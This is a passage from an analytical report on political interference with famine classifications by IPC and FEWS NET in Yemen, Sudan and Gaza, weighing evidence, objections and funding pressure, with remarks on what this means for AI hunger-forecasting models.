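The aid council, known as SCMCHA, denied all of this in a written reply to Reuters. It called the humanitarian crisis an "undisputed fact and not fabricated" and wrote that "no pressure was exerted on the committee". It said that data collection had followed standards agreed with WFP, and that WFP had selected half of the collectors. It also denied diverting aid or threatening aid workers, and said the arrests of UN staff were lawful.

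Parts of the denial are compatible with the accusation. Yemen did have a severe crisis, but the dispute was over whether particular towns belonged in Phase 4. If WFP chose half of the collectors, the Houthis could still have handpicked the rest. Reuters could not find out how the collectors had worked, and its account of the threats comes from one anonymous member. The finding that the data overstated hunger has better support, from three people inside IPC. ACAPS also mentioned the review publicly, in a March 2024 footnote saying that the analysis for Houthi-held governorates was "under quality review". But because IPC published nothing, outsiders can't check how large the overstatement was or which towns it affected.

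### What publishing nothing did

IPC had published two competing versions in South Sudan and a single version with a disclaimer in Ethiopia. In Yemen, it published figures only for government-held areas. In those areas, 4.56 million people, or 45 percent of the population, were in Phase 3 or 4 in the winter of 2023–24 (IPC, 2024).

The gap came at a bad time because food aid to Houthi-held areas stopped in December 2023. FEWS NET (2024) expected Phase 4 to emerge in several governorates where more than half the population had been receiving that aid. FEWS NET's ratings gave users some guidance, but the Food Security and Agriculture Cluster, which coordinates the agencies that deliver food, based its 2024 count of people in need on the most recently published IPC analysis. For Houthi-held areas, that was presumably the 2022 analysis. An update in late 2022 had revised the assumptions but not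 the underlying analysis of 208 Houthi-held districts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Houthi Restrictions Hinder UN Efforts to Study Food Security in Yemen*. If the cluster did use the 2022 analysis, IPC kept planners from using the inflated 2023 figures but left them relying on the doubtful 2022 ones.

IPC was right to withhold the Houthi-led analysis. If it had published the analysis with a warning, people would have copied the number into appeals and databases and soon left out the warning. The case for withholding the evaluation is that publishing it could have endangered analysts in Yemen, a concern that later arrests of UN staff make hard to dismiss. A short notice that an analysis had failed its review might have been a reasonable compromise. It would have warned users against the 2022 figures without giving new ones, although officials in Sana'a might still have looked for someone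 to punish.

If IPC refuses to publish a number, a party that wants a high one gains little, but a party that wants no finding could learn to spoil the survey and threaten the reviewers. The refusal also leaves AI developers without labels in the areas where the authorities interfered most.

### Data collection and detentions up to 2026

IPC's May 2026 analysis again covers only government-held areas, with 10.5 million people in 12 governorates. About 5 million of them were in Phase 3 or worse that spring (IPC, 2026). In the UN's 2026 overview, published on Humanitarian Action, more than 18 million people nationwide face acute food insecurity, including 5.8 million at emergency level. FEWS NET expected 15 to 16 million people nationwide to need food aid at the summer peak. These two national figures may not be strictly comparable, and there is too little evidence from the north to resolve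 the difference.

FAO and WFP surveyed households in every Houthi-held governorate between October 2025 and January 2026, according to FEWS NET's *Seasonal gains insufficient to improve Emergency (IPC Phase 4) outcomes* (2026). In each governorate, at least 20 percent of people had a level of hunger consistent with Phase 3. The evidence on malnutrition is weaker because analysts extrapolated malnutrition levels from earlier years' admissions to treatment. Admissions fell in 2025 and 2026, but FEWS NET warns that closed clinics and a lack of supplies may explain the drop. A model that used admissions to measure malnutrition could show an improvement when people had in fact lost access to treatment.

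WFP has paused all its activities in Houthi-held areas, which have had no food aid since September 2025. The Houthis are holding about 70 UN staff and have detained some for years, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026). Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026) reports that a second UN employee, Mohammad el Shami, has died in their custody. In August the authorities sent at least six detainees to a special criminal prosecutor, including a UN employee and three people who had worked for charities, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). None of these reports links the arrests to hunger surveys, but ACAPS lists the detentions and funding cuts among the reasons less data is available.

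Later events have also undermined the forecasts made in mid-2026. FEWS NET assumed in June that the informal truce would hold, but by late November renewed fighting had displaced more than 364,000 people.

Anticipation Hub's *Information and evidence in Yemen* (2022) recommended using machine learning and satellite data to compensate for gaps in the data. But satellite readings of rain and crops are of limited use in Yemen because the country imports about 85 percent of its food and most poor families have to buy theirs.

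## Sudan 2024 to 2026: a famine finding delayed, then rejected

In 2024 Sudan's government resisted a famine finding for Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur. That December it withdrew from IPC a day before IPC reported famine in five areas. Since April 2023 the army, which backs the UN-recognised government, had been at war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that took much of Darfur. Government officials headed the IPC working group, so one side in the war led the analysis of hunger in areas held by both.

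Zamzam camp dates from 2004 and lies just south of al-Fashir, the capital of North Darfur. In 2024 al-Fashir was the last major city in Darfur that the army and its allies held. Most supplies for the camp had to cross RSF territory.

### What Médecins Sans Frontières measured

IPC had misjudged the area before the dispute began. In August 2023 it rated al-Fashir and its surroundings Phase 4 and warned that war would make hunger worse. It then projected an improvement to Phase 3, assuming that the harvest would help and roads would reopen, according to Reuters' *A Fatal Delay*. But the harvest was below average and fighting wrecked the markets. Reuters does not suggest that anyone pressed for the hopeful projection. Daniel Maxwell, a member of the Famine Review Committee, told Reuters that IPC's methods had focused on weather and the economy and given conflict too little weight. An AI model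 that relies mainly on rainfall and prices could make the same mistake.

In January 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which ran the camp's only working health clinic, measured the upper arms of 659 randomly chosen children. Almost a quarter were acutely malnourished, according to MSF's *Urgent response needed amid high death rates and malnutrition crisis*. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) confirmed in part of Al Fasher, North Darfur* (2024) gives the figure as 23.1 percent, about eight points above the 15 percent famine threshold for arm measurements. A simple random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three points. Even if MSF's sampling method doubled the variance, the margin would be under five points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Malnutrition should be lowest in January, because the main harvest comes in December.

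The evidence on deaths was less clear. MSF reported 2.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, above the famine threshold of 2, but that rate includes deaths from injuries, which IPC leaves out. Without them, FEWS NET put the rate at 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.4. MSF also estimated that about 13 children were dying each day. Among the camp's roughly 66,000 children, that is about 2 deaths per 10,000 a day, half of IPC's alternative threshold for children under five.

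MSF's assessment covered malnutrition and deaths but not what families were eating. The evidence in January was therefore strong for one famine condition and borderline for another. It justified a famine review and an urgent warning but did not establish a famine.

### From February to August 2024

MSF published its results in February. In March IPC said it had too little data to update its ratings for Sudan, so it issued a short alert and promised a new analysis in May. In March and April MSF screened about 47,000 of the camp's children, roughly seven in ten, and reported that 29.4 percent were malnourished. Families who bring a child for screening may differ from those who don't, but sampling error hardly matters with so many children covered.

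The government, as head of the working group, refused to accept the January survey. Ibrahim Khatir, who ran North Darfur's health ministry, told Masri and colleagues at Reuters that MSF had exaggerated to raise money and that aid workers wanted "nice houses, cars, salaries". MSF did have a stake, since it was calling for a much larger relief effort, but in his quoted remarks Khatir identified no fault in how MSF chose or measured the children. Later screenings, some of them by Sudan's own health ministry, found similar or higher malnutrition, according to FEWS NET. MSF's staff also said that arm measurement alone often understates malnutrition in the area, so the survey was more likely to miss a famine than to indicate one wrongly.

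There was no new analysis in May. Reuters reviewed internal IPC communications that showed Sudanese officials resisting both an update and any assessment of whether areas were in famine. When the update appeared in late June, it rated Zamzam Phase 4, with about 10 percent of people in Phase 5, and listed the camp among 14 areas at risk of famine. It did not mention MSF's survey. The agriculture minister, Abubakr al-Bushra, still called the report flawed, saying nobody could collect such data in areas the RSF controlled. MSF had already collected the data in Zamzam, although access was a problem across Darfur.

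Al-Bushra gave other reasons in a letter that month to Jose Lopez, the head of the IPC. They were similar to objections that Sudan's ambassador to the UN had just raised in public. The ambassador had argued that a famine declaration would force the government to open a border crossing from Chad, which he called a "Pandora's box" because arms could reach the RSF through it. Lopez replied to Al-Bushra on 4 July that the risks of diverted aid and a wider war "go beyond the purpose and objectives of a Famine Review".

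This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the minister was asking IPC to consider the consequences of a famine finding. His fear of arms smuggling may well have been sincere, and it was a fair point to raise in talks about inspecting aid trucks, but it had no bearing on how many people in Zamzam were starving.

FEWS NET's analysts had separately concluded that Zamzam and two other camps, Abu Shouk and al-Salam, were in famine. As an IPC partner, FEWS NET could request a famine review without the working group's agreement, and it did so on the day the June report came out. The report alone would not have led to a review, because a risk-of-famine statement does not start one. On 1 August the Famine Review Committee confirmed famine in Zamzam. It judged MSF's data statistically valid and thought similar conditions were plausible in the other two camps.

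The finding still required a good deal of inference. FEWS NET gave it the weaker grade, "with reasonable evidence", although surveyors had measured only one of the three conditions, malnutrition, above its threshold. The siege of al-Fashir, which the RSF began in April, had ruled out a representative survey of food consumption. Analysts relied on other signs of starvation:

- the weekly market in Zamzam had stopped working;
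- sorghum and millet in al-Fashir cost 160 to 180 percent more than the three-year average;
- no food aid had arrived since April.

They reasoned that the death rate, 1.9 in January, had probably passed 2 by June after months of worsening hunger. Both inferences are convincing, but a critic could reasonably have asked for measurements. The government did not raise that objection about Zamzam, and it had tried to exclude the only good survey available.

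Reuters counts nearly seven months from MSF's survey to the famine finding. According to FEWS NET, Zamzam camp passed the famine thresholds in June, so the famine itself went unconfirmed for up to two months. The warning was delayed longer, since FEWS NET warned of a risk of famine in parts of Sudan in March and May, but IPC did not name Zamzam until late June.

It is hard to say how many lives an earlier finding would have saved. A warning in February would have come before the siege, but the World Food Programme's delivery in April was its first to Zamzam camp in almost a year. By November its convoys were again reaching only a small fraction of the people in the camp. Eric Reeves, who heads a charity working in Zamzam, told Reuters that the August finding had made "absolutely no difference" to people there.

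### How Reuters measured the graves

The committee also used evidence that neither the government nor the RSF had helped collect. In June 2024 Reuters published a study of burial grounds in Darfur, available as The African Mirror's *Sudan's cemeteries swell with fresh graves as hunger and disease spread* (2024). The journalists reviewed hundreds of satellite images taken over several years and compared how fast the area of new graves grew at each site in the first half of 2024 with the second half of 2023. In five communities they identified 14 burial grounds that were expanding faster in 2024, in some cases three times as fast.

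In Zamzam, one cemetery grew 26 percent faster and another grew about three times as fast. A large cemetery there grew 50 percent faster between 28 March and 3 May than in the previous three and a half months.

The journalists chose only communities with no fighting in the previous six months, so that battle deaths would not explain the growth in graves. Local leaders sent photographs and videos of fresh graves, which helped confirm what the images seemed to show. Reuters thought its estimates were probably too low because the method missed graves dug between older ones and small patches of graves that were hard to identify from above.

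A growing camp will also have more graves even if the death rate stays the same, and Reuters acknowledged that new arrivals might account for part of the increase in graves. The largest wave, 150,000 to 200,000 people, reached Zamzam from mid-May, according to IPC's *Famine in Sudan*. That was too late to explain the faster increase up to 3 May, though thousands had arrived earlier. Satellite images cannot show what people died of. Community leaders blamed malnutrition and disease, but FEWS NET noted that none of the leaders interviewed about this was in Zamzam.

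The committee used the study cautiously, as indirect evidence that deaths were increasing, according to TimesLIVE's *Global food monitor says famine has taken hold in Sudan's Darfur* (2024). The committee called the study and MSF's figures on malnutrition and deaths, taken together, a "convergence of evidence".

Reuters also counted individual graves, but its count came too late for the August finding. It identified more than 1,200 new graves dug in seven Zamzam cemeteries between June 2023 and November 2024. An average of 1.5 new graves appeared each day in December 2023, at least 1.6 in March 2024 and about 4 from August.

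These counts can't be turned into a death rate. Four deaths a day among 500,000 people is 0.08 per 10,000, which is lower than the death rate of almost any country at peace. In February, MSF estimated that 13 children were dying each day, while the images showed fewer than two new graves a day in total. The images must have missed most burials, perhaps especially those of small children.

The trend is more useful, provided that the share of missed graves stayed about the same. Between March and November the daily count rose by a factor of 2.5. If arrivals after mid-May increased the population by about half, and the population then stayed level, graves per person still rose by about two thirds. This rough estimate suggests that the extra people don't account for all the extra graves.

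Researchers had used cemetery images to estimate deaths before. *Date of introduction and epidemiologic patterns*, a study of Covid-19 in Mogadishu, Somalia, analysed six cemeteries and left out five smaller ones. The researchers estimated from interviews and field visits that the excluded sites took less than 20 percent of burials. A similar check in Zamzam would have made the grave counts much more informative.

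IPC's 2021 manual already allowed analysts to count graves in areas where they had little or no access. Nicholas Haan, one of the scale's creators, told Masri and colleagues that IPC was working with Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab on similar uses of satellite images and was also exploring machine learning. Grave counts could serve as a partial check on an AI forecast, because officials can keep a survey team out of a camp more easily than they can hide its cemeteries. If a model predicted improving conditions while nearby cemeteries were growing faster, analysts would have reason to recheck the surveys behind the forecast.

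### Sudan's withdrawal in December 2024

At least a dozen aid workers and diplomats said tension between the government and aid agencies rose after the August finding, according to The Korea Times' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading*. The backlog of visa applications from charities grew sharply, and the share approved fell. One senior aid official said the government had told agencies there were "no legitimate needs in Darfur" and that those who kept working there should not expect visas. In October the government pressed the UN to remove its top aid official for Darfur, who had travelled there without authorisation, and the UN complied. The government did not answer questions about the visas or the removal, though it had previously said it approved most visas.

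That same month the government temporarily stopped the working group's new analysis. When work resumed, the group left out key malnutrition data and stopped short of finding famine, according to the Famine Review Committee. Leaving out nutrition surveys can prevent a famine finding even if no one alters a number.

On 23 December, the day before IPC was due to publish, al-Bushra announced in a letter that Sudan was suspending its participation. He accused IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity", according to Reuters' *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (2024). IPC had announced in November a rule that lets its own experts take over an obstructed analysis. It published the Sudan report on schedule.

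The committee found that famine had persisted in Zamzam and spread to Abu Shouk and al-Salam. It also found famine among both residents and displaced people in the Western Nuba Mountains. WFP's *Food and nutrition crisis deepens across Sudan* counts these two groups as separate areas, for a total of five. The committee projected famine in five more areas of North Darfur by May 2025, including al-Fashir, and identified a risk of famine in another 17 areas. Nationally, IPC estimated that 24.6 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, 3.5 million more than it had projected in June, and that at least 638,000 were in Phase 5.

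Al-Bushra objected that the report lacked up-to-date malnutrition data. Data were scarce, and the IPC classified famine only where it had reliable evidence. But the government-led group had itself set aside malnutrition data that the committee considered important. The lack of surveys in some places is also not evidence that hunger was milder there.

He repeated his "serious concerns" about data from RSF territory. An armed group can distort surveys, as the Houthis did in Yemen, so his concern was worth checking. But it was a weak argument against the findings for the three camps, which were in or near al-Fashir, a city the army still held. Those places were hard to survey because of the RSF's siege.

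The minister had better support for his claim that the growing season had been successful. IPC's *Sudan* confirms that above-average rain had helped farmers wherever they could reach their fields. IPC had already lowered its national estimate of people in Phase 3 or worse because of the good season, from 25.6 million in the lean season to 24.6 million after the harvest. But good rain did little for displaced families with no access to farmland.

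After publication, the foreign ministry also called the report "essentially speculative" and complained that IPC had not consulted the government's technical team on the final version, according to The New Arab's *Sudan government rejects UN-backed famine declaration*. The first charge confuses the five projected famines, which were forecasts and could turn out wrong, with the five current ones, which described conditions that IPC had evidence for.

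The complaint about consultation is the government's strongest procedural objection, and it may be accurate. A government that has taken part in an analysis can reasonably expect to see the final version and get a response to its corrections. Al-Bushra said that IPC had not considered the discrepancies he reported, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN*. But better consultation would not have changed the malnutrition data, and because the government had twice delayed the analysis, IPC had good reason not to wait for its approval.

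Officials also maintained that malnutrition was about the same as before the war. They could have supported this claim by publishing surveys. In Zamzam, screenings by their own health ministry suggested that malnutrition had risen.

### Analysis without the government, 2025 and 2026

The IPC continued to assess Sudan after the government left the IPC system. In November 2025 the Famine Review Committee found famine in al-Fashir and in Kadugli, a besieged town in South Kordofan. Al-Fashir was one of the five areas where the committee had projected famine by May 2025. The finding supports the committee's judgement about where famine was likely, but doesn't show that famine had begun there by May.

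In Ethiopia, by contrast, IPC's work stopped when the government ended its co-operation. One likely reason for the difference is that Sudan's government did not control much of Darfur and could not keep every survey team out. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026) reports that teams have carried out standard nutrition surveys across much of Darfur since January 2026. These surveys weaken al-Bushra's earlier claim that collecting data in RSF areas was impossible, although analysts still have to ask whether the RSF influenced the results.

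WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reports that the May 2026 analysis put nearly 19.5 million people in Phase 3 or worse. Associated Press' *Sudan's famine risk worsened by conflict, draught and funding shortages, report says* (2026) reports that 135,000 of them were in Phase 5. Both figures are well below those of December 2024. Some of the fall may reflect real improvement, but the count also falls when people die or flee abroad.

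On 12 October 2026 the IPC issued an alert that conditions were deteriorating quickly in Darfur and the neighbouring Kordofan region. Drought linked to El Niño was affecting more than half of the country, and treatment centres in North and South Darfur were admitting many more children with severe malnutrition. The two camps in South Darfur that had passed the 30 percent famine threshold for malnutrition had rates of 38 and 30.8 percent, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The lower rate is so close to the threshold that sampling error could account for the difference. Later that month Britain and 31 partners urged the warring parties to lift restrictions on aid, according to Radio Dabanga's *UK-led warning* (2026).

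FAO, WFP and UNICEF presented the May figures jointly. IPC's online summary of the October alert omits who now leads the analysis and whether the government has resumed any part in it. IPC should put both facts beside the figures, because government officials headed the group that left out malnutrition data in 2024. Anyone who uses the Sudan ratings to train a model needs to know which ratings came from that group.

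## Gaza 2025 and 2026: a dispute over method and a threat to funding

On 22 August 2025 IPC reported famine in Gaza governorate, the part of the Gaza Strip that includes Gaza City. Israel was at war with Hamas there and controlled what entered the Strip. It published about 60 pages of technical objections to the finding, demanded a retraction and threatened to ask IPC's donors to withdraw their funding. Several of the objections have merit, so this case is harder to judge than the earlier ones.

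### What IPC measured and what it inferred

A team from several agencies, with no government in the lead, assessed the Strip between 30 July and 4 August. IPC excluded the warring parties to preserve its neutrality, according to Israel National News. The team could not decide whether deaths in Gaza governorate had passed the famine threshold, so it rated the governorate "at least" Phase 4 and referred the question to the Famine Review Committee. The committee found Famine with reasonable evidence, the weaker grade. The table shows the results in its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025).

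| Governorate | 1 July–15 August 2025 | Projection to 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Famine | Famine |
| Deir al-Balah | Phase 4 | Famine |
| Khan Younis | Phase 4 | Famine |
| North Gaza | Unclassified for lack of data | Unclassified |
| Rafah | Not analysed (largely empty) | Not analysed |

Across the Strip, IPC classified more than half a million people in Phase 5 and another 1.07 million in Phase 4, according to the Food Security Cluster (2025). IPC expected the number in Phase 5 to reach 641,000 by the end of September. Many of the people in Phase 5 were in Deir al-Balah and Khan Younis, where IPC had not yet found a famine, although news reports often described everyone in Phase 5 as living in one.

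The best evidence was on food. In a July phone survey of 504 households in Gaza governorate, 36 percent reported very severe hunger on the household hunger scale, above the 20 percent threshold. For malnutrition, analysts had only arm measurements of children screened at clinics, feeding programmes and vaccination sessions. The malnutrition rate in the July results in the report's annex averaged about 16 percent, just over the 15 percent threshold, and the committee estimated that it was doubling about every four weeks. The committee had no direct evidence on deaths from malnutrition. It inferred that the death rate had passed its threshold too, based on the hunger, the malnutrition and the collapse of health care and clean water.

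### The threshold for arm measurement

Israel's Foreign Ministry first accused IPC of cutting the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 percent "for this report only" (JURIST, *Famine confirmed in Gaza, sparking renewed calls for ceasefire and humanitarian access*, 2025). The accusation is false, because the 15 percent threshold was in IPC's 2021 manual and the committee had used it for Gaza since March 2024. Alex de Waal, who heads the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that using arm measurement was "standard practice, not a lowered or new threshold" (Thomas, *Israel's claim IPC changed methodology is false, famine expert says*).

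The arm cut-off is the same at every age from six months to five years, so a badly underweight four-year-old can measure above it while a small baby measures below it. In many populations, weight-for-height identifies more malnourished children than arm measurement does, so IPC sets a higher threshold for weight-for-height. IPC said in its reply of 30 August that weight-for-height generally finds about twice as many. The committee had calculated a ratio of 1.9 for the Middle East from nine surveys.

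Israel made a better argument on 11 September in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli defence agency that manages the entry of aid. It argued that a 15 percent threshold was too low for Gaza. It said the nine surveys came from Yemen, Jordan and Iraq, which had separate ratios of 1.33, 1.28 and 0.68. Israel preferred a ratio of about 1.3, which would put the famine threshold at 23 percent.

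Neither ratio is a firm basis for a threshold. According to Israel's document, the median malnutrition rates in the nine surveys were 2.28 percent by weight-for-height and 1.23 percent by arm measurement. A ratio between two such low rates is a poor guide to a place where about one child in six is malnourished. In Pibor, the committee had instead added 10 points to the arm-measurement rate. Doing the same with Gaza's 16 percent gives 26 percent, below the famine threshold, while multiplying by 1.9 gives just over 30 percent. Two Yemeni districts that Israel cites had almost the same rate by arm measurement, 25.6 and 26 percent, but rates of 7.6 and 33.2 percent by weight-for-height.

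Israel also quotes a paper by two specialists, Bilukha and Leidman, who advised against converting between the measures at all. Their advice undermines Israel's 23 percent as much as IPC's 15 percent. De Waal's comment refutes the claim that IPC had changed its rules but doesn't show that 15 percent is the right threshold for Gaza.

IPC's rules allow for some of this uncertainty. A rate above 15 percent can mean either Phase 4 or Phase 5, and analysts must use other evidence to choose between them. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) points out that the committee used the same threshold in four of its five Gaza reviews without putting malnutrition in Phase 5. This also weakens Israel's complaint that, in a worldwide set of 882 surveys, six times as many pass the arm threshold as the weight-for-height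 threshold. The extra surveys would only be candidates for a Phase 5 malnutrition rating, not famine findings.

### Which July data the committee used

Israel next objected that IPC had used only half of its July screenings. The annex covered 7,519 children. The full July data covered 15,749, with a malnutrition rate of 12 to 13.5 percent, below the threshold, according to Human Rights Voices' *Israel threatens to target UN hunger monitor's funding over 'fabricated' famine report*.

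IPC replied that the committee had added results it received on 12 August to the annexed data and had drawn its charts from the combined data. If so, the committee had not ignored the other half of the data, but the published annex did not contain the data behind its most important chart.

In September, Israel alleged that the new dataset had faults of its own:

- it gave averages that did not correct for children's ages;
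- it included a group of just 12 children, 11 of them malnourished, although IPC requires at least 200;
- it moved a large group of results with low malnutrition from late July to early July, which made the rise look steeper.

The 12 children probably made little difference. The committee says it weighted results by sample size, and 11 malnourished children among several thousand would raise the average by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. Age matters more, because children under two have thinner arms. If the screenings included too many of them, correcting for age could lower a rate of 16 percent to below 15 percent. The committee's report describes an age correction in the team's figures but mentions only a sample-size adjustment for the charts.

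In December the committee said that agencies update the screening database almost daily, so data extracted on different dates will differ. It said the differences had not changed any result significantly. Frequent updates could plausibly explain the changed totals, but the committee did not address the age correction or the moved dates. It could settle both questions by publishing anonymised records with each child's age, arm measurement and screening date.

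The two sides also disagreed about who came to be screened. Israel argued that clinics attract the worst-off families and that IPC's own guidance rules out health facilities as monitoring sites. IPC replied that hospital surroundings were relatively safe places where people from nearby communities gathered. The committee believed that the screenings understated malnutrition, because many of the children screened were receiving extra food and programmes often left out children already in treatment. Both biases are plausible, and without a random survey nobody knows which was larger.

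A similar problem affected the food data. A second July survey, of 350 households in Gaza governorate, found very severe hunger in only 12 percent, compared with 36 percent in the first, a gap far too large to be chance. IPC replied that the first survey was better in several respects. Its provider had collected data continuously since late 2023 and asked about more kinds of hardship, whereas the second survey re-interviewed households that had agreed to take part months earlier. Those are fair reasons to prefer the first survey, but the committee should have given them in the main text, where it presented only the first survey's figure. It did recommend checking whether different organisations' Arabic translations of the hunger questions matched, since different wording could explain part of the gap.

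### Deaths that nobody measured

Israel's strongest objection concerns the number of deaths. By 15 August, Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition since early 2024, and the recent average was six a day. The famine threshold for Gaza governorate was equivalent to about 188 deaths a day. Israel alleged that the IPC had "invented 182 virtual deaths" to make up the difference, according to Jewish News' *Israel demands retraction of 'fraudulent' Gaza famine report* (2025).

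The committee did not add any number of deaths, and the ministry's count and the threshold cover different deaths. The ministry counted six deaths that it officially attributed to malnutrition, while the threshold also includes people who die of disease because malnutrition has weakened them. Many people were also dying at home or unable to reach a hospital. But the difference is thirtyfold, and the committee had no measurement of how much of it the uncounted deaths would explain.

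Earlier surveys do not fill the gap either. A household survey covering October 2023 to January 2025 found about 1 death per 10,000 people a day, including violent deaths. A phone survey in spring 2024 found 0.55 deaths per 10,000 a day from all causes, and the committee acknowledged then that the survey showed no evidence of famine-level mortality. Conditions had become much worse by July 2025, so these results don't rule out a famine, but they don't support the claim that deaths had passed 2 per 10,000 a day.

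The committee also wrote that an "exponential increase" in deaths was following the rise in malnutrition. Israel replied that the ministry's daily count had been flat since 20 July. The ministry's total had reached 313 by 27 August, according to Reuters' *Israel asks global hunger monitor to retract report of famine in Gaza* (2025), which was 73 more deaths in 12 days, or still about six a day. A flat daily count could mean that overwhelmed hospitals were missing more deaths, or that the extra food arriving in August was helping, but it is not evidence of exponential growth.

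Responsibility for the lack of a proper survey is also disputed. De Waal told the BBC that Israel would not permit humanitarian data collection. Israel says that IPC never asked to send in staff for a survey, and that independent researchers managed one during the war. According to the committee, agencies planned a household survey during the ceasefire of January to March 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

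The famine finding was therefore defensible but less certain than it sounded. Because deaths were inferred, it needed clear evidence on food and malnutrition, but the malnutrition rate was close to a disputed threshold and the food surveys gave conflicting results.

### Aid and falling prices

Israel accused IPC of leaving out a sharp rise in aid. The committee had used Israeli delivery figures, from COGAT. It compared them with a minimum of about 62,000 tonnes of food a month and found that deliveries had fallen short since April. No food had entered Gaza between 2 March and 19 May.

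The two sides' estimates are closer than their language suggests. Israel says that food delivered during the ceasefire should have lasted until early July, and the committee cites an analysis that estimates it would run out by 14 July. Israel says deliveries in May and June provided only 1,600 kilocalories per person a day. It says July's deliveries provided 2,106, about the standard requirement, but its document gives two different tonnages for that figure, 47,116 and 53,671.

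The more serious omission is that the committee reported prices only from July, although it had extended the period under review from the end of July to 15 August. Israel counted 48,270 tonnes of food in the first 13 days of August, and its sources show prices falling steeply from late July. The committee conceded that food supplies in August might reach the monthly minimum, but argued that people starved for months need more than the minimum to recover.

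Much of the food was also not reaching the weakest people. Between May and August, people or armed groups intercepted 83 percent of UN aid trucks, according to UN statistics cited by FDD (2025), a think tank sceptical of the famine finding. Someone presumably ate most of that food, so it belongs in an estimate of the total supply, but it is poor evidence that malnourished children were eating.

### The demand for retraction

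On 27 August Eden Bar Tal, the director general of Israel's Foreign Ministry, wrote to IPC asking for an urgent review, which was reasonable given the problems with the data. He also demanded that IPC retract the report until the review was complete. He wrote that Israel would ask IPC's donors to stop funding it if it did not produce a new report within two weeks. Reuters lists the funders as Britain, Canada, the European Union and Germany.

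IPC replied on 30 August without retracting anything, and Israel published its long rebuttal the day after the deadline. It isn't clear whether Israel then approached the donors, or whether any of them cut funding in response. IPC was still publishing analyses of Gaza in July 2026. The demand for a retraction was realistic, though, since FEWS NET had retracted an alert on Gaza in December 2024.

Israel's rebuttal also reproduced social media posts from October 2023 in which two committee members accused Israel of genocide. Such posts are a fair reason to ask whether a reviewer should step aside, but they don't show that any figure is wrong. A UN spokesman defended the data as "robust", according to Fox News. The committee made itself easier to accuse of taking sides by recommending "maximum pressure to achieve a ceasefire". Relief agencies may well have needed a ceasefire, but recommending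 one was not part of classifying hunger.

### Later findings on Gaza

In September, agencies released screening data up to the end of August, which critics took as further evidence that IPC had exaggerated. IPC said it could not review the new data because of volatile conditions and population movements, and tentatively planned an analysis for November, according to Human Rights Voices' *Updated Gaza data shows famine claims likely inflated by UN-backed monitor*. In December, the committee reaffirmed that there had been famine in Gaza governorate from July to mid-August.

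It also defended IPC's past projections. In March 2024 IPC had warned that famine was "imminent", and critics point out that it did not come. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine* attributes the reprieve to a temporary surge in aid from May to August 2024. The committee argues that a projection that prevents a famine by prompting action should count as "effective, rather than inaccurate". Israel answers that it had begun expanding access before IPC published its warnings.

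The committee's argument is sound in principle, but people could use it to excuse any failed projection. To prevent that, forecasters can record in advance how much aid they expect and what would happen with more or less of it. Analysts can then check the aid and hunger forecasts separately. AI forecasts need the same record, because otherwise a model that correctly warns of a famine will appear inaccurate whenever its warning helps prevent one.

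In July 2026 IPC reported that hunger had eased since the famine. It credited reduced fighting and Israel's decision to let in more aid, according to Arab News' *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026). About 1.2 million people were in Phase 3 or worse from mid-April to June. IPC projected a rise to 1.4 million, or 67 percent of the population, by December, as agencies short of funds cut aid. COGAT rejected this report too, pointing to aid deliveries and calling its methods flawed, according to Halabi (2026), in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*.

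### A test for telling criticism from pressure

Israel's response to the famine finding included both criticism and pressure, so a test has to judge each objection or demand separately. Five questions help:

- Can outsiders check the survey, number or rule in dispute?
- Is the objector asking for better evidence or for a particular answer?
- Will the objector punish the monitor for giving the wrong answer?
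- Has the objector helped others to collect or see the missing data?
- Does the objector apply the same standard to findings it likes?

The complaint about the July screenings is criticism, because it names a dataset and anyone with the records could check it. South Sudan's doubts about mothers measuring their own children's arms are criticism for the same reason. The threat to IPC's funding is pressure, because it penalised IPC for standing by its answer. The Sudanese minister's warning about opening a border crossing is also pressure, because it concerned only the consequences of a famine finding.

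Israel's record on the last two questions is mixed. It published detailed aid figures, but it disputes the claim that it blocked surveys. It also kept criticising IPC's methods when the news improved in 2026, which could mean that its objections were sincere or that it would have rejected any IPC report.

The test doesn't show who is right, so IPC should correct any real error, whatever the critic's motive, and publish any threat that came with the complaint. IPC's own conduct has to pass the test too. It fails the first question because outsiders still cannot check each child's results from the July screenings.

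## FEWS NET 2024 to 2026: pressure from the government that pays

FEWS NET depends on a single donor, the US government, whereas Israel would have had to persuade several donors to cut off IPC's funding. In December 2024 US officials had FEWS NET retract an alert on northern Gaza. An aid freeze then shut the service down for about five months in 2025. In the summer of 2026 it stopped reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, where the US had cut aid. Officials objected to a particular finding only in the Gaza case.

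### The North Gaza alert

Israel began a large military operation in North Gaza, the Strip's northernmost governorate, in October 2024, and very little food got in. In November, FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) Will Likely Occur in North Gaza* (2024) warned that famine was likely if the blockade continued. It estimated that 75,000 to 95,000 people were there.

In a second alert, dated 23 December, FEWS NET judged that the governorate had now passed the famine thresholds for food and child malnutrition, according to JTA's *US ambassador to Israel calls Gaza famine warning ‘inaccurate,’ prompting review*. FEWS NET expected the death rate to cross the third threshold in the first three months of 2025 unless Israel changed its policy on food. It put the daily toll at "at least two to 15 people", according to JNS.

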